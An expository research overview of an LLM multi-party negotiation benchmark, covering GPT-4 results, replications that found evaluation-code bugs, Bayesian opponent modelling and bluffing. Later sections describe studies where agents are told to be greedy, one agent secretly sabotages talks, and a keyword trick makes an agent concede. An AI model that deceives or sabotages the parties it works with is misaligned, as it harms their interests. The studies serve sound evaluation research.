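These options make 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 720 possible deals. Each party's favourite deal is worth 100 points to it. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) later used a harder version with the same scores in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*. The last column of the table gives the limits for that version.

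| Party | What it values most | Limit in the original | Limit in the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SportCo (veto) | A large loan | 55 | 53 |
| Department of Tourism (veto) | A small loan | 65 | 70 |
| Environmental League | Ecology, then buildings on land | 50 | 45 |
| Labour union | Union hiring | 50 | 50 |
| Other cities | Compensation | 31 | 50 |
| Mayor | A large loan | 30 | 55 |

A deal passes if it meets the limits of at least five parties, including SportCo and the Department of Tourism. In the original version, 55 deals pass, and 12 of them meet all six parties' limits. In the harder version, 21 pass and only three meet all six limits, mainly because the mayor and the other cities demand much more.

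Under the published scores for the harder version, SportCo and the Department would both accept 69 of the 720 deals, but all six parties would accept only 21. In 14 of the 18 deals that exactly five parties would accept, the other cities are the party that would refuse, so getting everyone to agree mostly depends on meeting the cities' minimum score.

All three unanimous deals have mixed buildings, ecological balance and $300 million in compensation. Two of them differ only in the hiring rule. The third has equal hiring and a $1 billion loan, and the parties can't reach it from the other two by changing one term at a time without passing through a deal that some party would reject. If they start from the deal with two union workers for every other worker and a $2 billion loan, changing only the hiring rule leaves the cities two points short of their minimum, and changing only the loan leaves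 SportCo three points short.

These counts include deals that leave a party exactly at its limit. Konishi and colleagues' formula requires a party's score to exceed its limit. Under that rule, only 18 deals would pass and one would suit all six parties.

SportCo opens the talks with its favourite deal. All six parties then speak in random order in each of four rounds, for 24 turns in total. On each turn, a party either supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one. The parties may say which options matter to them but must not reveal their scores. According to their prompts, any deal above their limit is better than none. After the last turn, SportCo names a final deal, and a program compares it with each party's limit.

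### Success as deals became scarcer

Abdelnabi and colleagues made acceptable deals rarer by changing the limits. They gave all six roles to GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, though newer models have long since surpassed it. The second column of the table gives the chance that 24 different deals drawn at random from the 720 include at least one that passes.

| Deals that pass (suit all six) | 24 random deals include one that passes | SportCo proposed one at some point | Final deal passed | Final deal suited all six |
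|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 (12) | 86% | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| 30 (4) | 65% | 85% | 65% | 25% |
| 17 (2) | 44% | 70% | 30% | 5% |

Random proposals are less likely to find a deal that all six parties accept. The chance is about 34% when there are 12 such deals and about 10% when there are three, as in the harder version.

GPT-4 did much better than chance. SportCo makes only about six of the proposals in a game, and six random deals would include at least one passing deal 38% of the time in the easiest setting and 13% in the hardest. A single random final deal would pass 8% of the time in the easiest setting and 2% in the hardest.

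The model was worse at settling on a good deal than at proposing one. In at least 40% of games in the hardest setting, SportCo proposed a deal that would have passed, but its final proposal failed. SportCo can check a deal against its own limit but can only guess the other five parties' limits. With only 20 games per setting, the difference between 81% and 65% could be chance, but the fall to 30% probably isn't.

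The prompt mattered as much as the scarcity of acceptable deals. The 81% success rate came from the best of six prompts, and the worst reached only 15% with the same limits. Removing an instruction to think about the other parties' preferences lowered success from 81% to 60%.

GPT-4 could infer many of the parties' preferences from the description of the game. Before any talks, Abdelnabi and colleagues asked each agent to guess every party's favourite option on each issue, and GPT-4 was right 61% of the time. It often recognised that a party had no stake in an issue, which it could not have done from names alone without relevant general knowledge.

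### What two replications found

If the description reveals so much, the talks may add little. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* by letting SportCo choose a deal using only its own scores and the public description, with no messages from the other parties.

With GPT-4o mini, SportCo's final deal passed in 80% of games with talks, 80% when SportCo reasoned alone for six rounds, and 90% when it reasoned alone only once. With the open model Qwen 2.5 32B, the deal passed in 60% of games with talks, and SportCo also found a passing deal alone. García and colleagues conclude that the game mostly measures how well a model can infer a compromise from the set-up, not communication or negotiation.

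Their evidence supports that conclusion best for deals that need only five parties. Each result comes from only ten games. With a different prompt, GPT-4o mini passed in 70% of games with talks and 30% alone. Qwen satisfied all six parties in 30% of games with talks but never alone. The description may show that the cities want compensation, but not that $300 million is enough and $150 million is not.

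García and colleagues also count 77 acceptable deals in the original game, not 55, and attribute the difference to a bug. It may instead come from SportCo's prompt, which promises it 10 extra points if everyone agrees. In the published scores, 22 deals satisfy the other five parties and give SportCo between 45 and 54 points. The bonus brings all 22 up to SportCo's limit of 55 points, which would account for the difference. SportCo therefore needs only 45 points from the deal itself if everyone else accepts, but 55 otherwise, so its limit is not a single number.

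Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, found a more serious problem with the bonus. The original evaluation code lowered SportCo's limit by 10 points whether or not the others agreed. Applying this reduction to every deal would raise the number of passing deals from 55 to 108. The code also used SportCo's last readable deal when it could not read the final one. Both errors would make agents look more successful, so GPT-4's 81% may be somewhat too high. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues corrected both in their own runs.

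Newer models nearly solved the five-party version. Two open models that learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 passed in 90% and 95% of 20 games, and satisfied all six parties in 65% and 55%. Rankings of models are less reliable, because the best prompt for one model was not the best for another. Across 16 prompts, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 80% to 95%.

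A simple program that used no language also did well. In Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' version, each party in turn changes the current deal in its own favor, one randomly chosen issue at a time, until it reaches its limit. The final deal passed 63% of the time and satisfied all six parties 47% of the time. GPT-4's final deals had passed more often (81%) but satisfied all six parties less often (33%).

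The program works without estimating anyone's limit because every party knows its own limit, acts on it honestly, and stops asking for more once it is met. If the cities kept improving the deal after reaching their limit, they would take points that SportCo or the Department needed. The result therefore shows how well honest, modest demands work in this game, not how to find a deal among parties that hide their limits.

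### Learning scores from offers and messages

Konishi and colleagues returned to inference. Their agents keep a list of hypotheses about every other party's scores and update it with Bayes' rule, using the deals each party proposes and what it says.

Agents interpret offers following Hindriks and Tykhonov's method. Five issues give 120 rankings by importance and 720 combinations of score patterns within the issues, so an agent tracks 86,400 hypotheses about each of the other parties.

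A language model first turns each statement in a message into a simple signal, such as "prefers a large loan" or "hiring matters more than ecology". The agent then calculates how likely that signal would be under each hypothesis. The probability that a party stresses an issue is that issue's share of the party's total weight, so a party that gives half its weight to compensation is three times as likely to stress it as one that gives it a sixth.

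In the pump example, the buyer still favoured the wrong order of priorities after four offers. If the supplier now says that price matters most to it, the odds shift towards the correct order by a factor of 1.5, because price has a weight of 1/2 under that order and 1/3 under the wrong one.

| Evidence | Warranty, price, delivery | Price, warranty, delivery (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Four offers | 60% | 37% |
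| The supplier says once that price matters most | 50% | 47% |
| The supplier says it again | 41% | 56% |

The last row also shows a weakness in the formula, which treats the repeated statement as new evidence although the supplier may only be restating its position. The formula also treats an offer and its accompanying message as independent, so it counts the evidence twice when a supplier asks for a high price and explains why it needs one.

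Konishi and colleagues tested the method on the harder version of the game with GPT-4.1, playing 500 games with each method.

| How the agents estimated scores | Who estimated | All six satisfied | At least five satisfied | A "valid" deal came up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | Nobody | 37% | 76% | 97% |
| Offers only | SportCo | 45% | 82% | 97% |
| Offers only | Everyone | 56% | 92% | 99% |
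| Offers and messages | SportCo | 46% | 78% | 96% |
| Offers and messages | Everyone | 62% | 89% | 98% |
| The model guesses the scores directly | Everyone | 32% | 69% | 93% |

Tracking offers accounted for most of the improvement in unanimous agreement, from 37% to 56%. Messages added six more points, about the smallest difference that 500 games can distinguish from chance. Messages did not help with five-party deals, where tracking offers alone did slightly better. Asking the model to write down everyone's scores directly worked worse than having no estimates.

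It is less clear that agreement improved because the estimates were accurate. The mean squared error of SportCo's estimates was 159 with offers and messages, 163 with direct guesses and 189 with offers alone. If the average covers all 19 options equally, guessing 10 points for every option of every party would also give an error of about 189. The method that used offers alone still raised unanimous agreement by 19 points, though its estimates were no closer, on this measure, than that flat guess. Perhaps the agents needed only to know which options a party liked, or making every agent consider the others' interests helped in itself.

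The estimates were also poor for the party that mattered most, the other cities. With offers and messages, the error for the cities was 217, the largest of the five, or about 15 points per option. The cities get 50 points from one of the three unanimous deals and 48 from a nearly identical deal that falls below their limit. An agent whose estimates are off by that much can't tell these deals apart.

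### Finding a deal and recognising it

In 97% of the games without explicit estimates, at least one valid deal came up during the talks, but the final deal satisfied five parties in only 76% and all six in 37%. The agents seem to have usually come across an acceptable deal and failed to recognise it.

That reading depends on what "valid" means, and Konishi and colleagues don't say whether a valid deal must satisfy five parties or all six. They probably mean five, as in Abdelnabi and colleagues' similar measure. Random play also supports five, because 24 random deals would include a five-party deal about 51% of the time but a six-party deal only 10% of the time.

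If so, the main difficulty with five-party deals was recognizing them. In at least a fifth of the games, a party had proposed an acceptable deal, but SportCo ended with one that failed. The figures don't show how often anyone proposed one of the three unanimous deals, so those may also have been hard to find.

Recognising an acceptable deal requires knowing the parties' limits as well as their scores. If SportCo knew the cities' scores exactly, it could tell that one deal gives them 54 points and another 35, but not whether either is enough. A computer given every party's scores and limits could check all 720 deals instantly.

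### What learning the limits would take

Konishi and colleagues leave limits and bluffing to future work. The harder version of the game shows what would be involved. Suppose SportCo has already learned everyone's scores and every limit except the cities'. It considers two deals, both with mixed buildings, ecological balance and a $2 billion loan:

- The $150 million deal, with two union workers for every other worker, gives SportCo 64 points and the cities 35.
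- The $300 million deal, with priority for union members, gives SportCo 54 points and the cities 54.

The other four parties would accept either one. The cities get at most 54 points in any deal that those four and SportCo accept, so a unanimous deal exists only if the cities' limit is 54 or less.

SportCo thinks the limit is equally likely to be 30, 50 or 60. It proposes the $150 million deal and then the $300 million deal, and the cities object to both. If the cities object honestly, the first objection rules out 30 and the second rules out 50. The table compares this with cities that bluff by objecting half the time to deals they would accept.

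| Cities' limit | Before the talks | Honest, after one objection | Honest, after two | Bluffing, after one | Bluffing, after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 14% |
| 50 | 33% | 50% | 0% | 40% | 29% |
| 60 | 33% | 50% | 100% | 40% | 57% |

If the cities are honest, SportCo now knows that no unanimous deal exists, but if they bluff half the time, there is still a 43% chance that the $300 million deal would satisfy everyone.

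The result therefore depends on how often the cities bluff, which SportCo can't tell from the objections. If the cities always object, SportCo learns nothing about their limit from their objections. A fixed rate of bluffing is also unrealistic, since the cities have more reason to bluff if they expect SportCo to give way. SportCo could learn the rate from earlier negotiations if it knew afterwards what the cities' limit had been, but it learns from the final vote only whether one deal met that limit.

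If SportCo didn't know the cities' scores either, it would need to track limits and scores together. With 21 possible limits, from 0 to 100 in steps of five, the 86,400 hypotheses for each party would grow to about 1.8 million. A computer could handle that many, but the 24 turns provide few observations for choosing among the hypotheses.

The agents would also need a rule for acting on the estimates. SportCo can safely propose either deal, because the other four parties are enough to pass it. It scores 10 points less on the $300 million deal than on the $150 million one, which equals the bonus that the original prompt offers for unanimity. If SportCo cared only about its own score, it would therefore never gain by choosing the $300 million deal. The rate of unanimous agreement thus also measures how willing SportCo is to give up points for the sixth party.

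The voting rule affects who can profit from a bluff. If the cities exaggerate their limit, SportCo may decide that they want too much and build a deal without them. The Department of Tourism has a veto, so SportCo has to take its claims seriously. If the Department, whose limit is 70, convinced SportCo that it needed 80, SportCo would drop the two unanimous deals that give the Department 72 and 74, leaving only the one that gives it 90.

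Making one party greedy lowered success in some experiments and raised it in others. Abdelnabi and colleagues told one agent at a time to get as many points as possible. GPT-4's success fell from 81% to 57% with a greedy Environmental League, and to 27% with a greedy SportCo. In Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' runs, a greedy SportCo also lowered success, but a greedy Environmental League raised it from 55% to 80% with GPT-4o mini and from 85% to 95% with Qwen2.5-72B. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may have made concessions sooner.

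### Nearby work in 2026

Other recent systems estimate something close to a party's limit. In *MIND* (2026), a system for planning group trips, a language model rates how firm another party is from 1 to 10 based on its wording. "Must" and "essential" score 9 or 10, while "prefer" scores 4 or less. The agent gives way if the other party seems to care more than it does. This method takes little computation and may work among friends, but anyone who learns the rule can get the agent to give way by saying "must".

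*TERMS-Bench* scores estimates of a hidden limit, but only for one opponent and one price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) argues that a language model's ability to model its partner is separate from its ability to carry out a strategy over several turns. If that is right, adding limits to Konishi and colleagues' method might improve the estimates without improving the deals.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) changes the game in a way that could help an agent learn the other parties' limits. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each. They vote openly on every proposal, and a deal needs four of the five votes. Each vote is evidence about the voter's limit, whereas in the original game the parties only talk until SportCo names its final deal.

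One of the parties secretly wants the talks to fail. The others can't tell directly whether a refusal comes from this saboteur or from an honest party with a high limit, which is an extreme form of the bluffing problem. The same parties meet again over new projects, and after each game every agent updates a trust score for each other party instead of an estimate of that party's limit. In one version, the model counts a party's helpful and unhelpful acts, and a formula turns the counts into a score that gives less weight to older games.

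The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but this didn't reliably lead to more agreements. Trust scores raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the prompt explained how to use them. Strong models in TERMS-Bench similarly struggled to turn correct probabilities into better prices.

A yes vote also did not always mean that the deal met the voter's limit. Without trust scores, GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning off reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but in about two-thirds of them at least one party accepted a deal below its limit. With reasoning on, it agreed in 95.5% of games and the rate of such deals fell to 14.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, never accepted a deal below its limit but agreed in only 47% of games. Inferring limits from yes votes would therefore have worked for Gemini but often failed for GPT-5.4-Mini.
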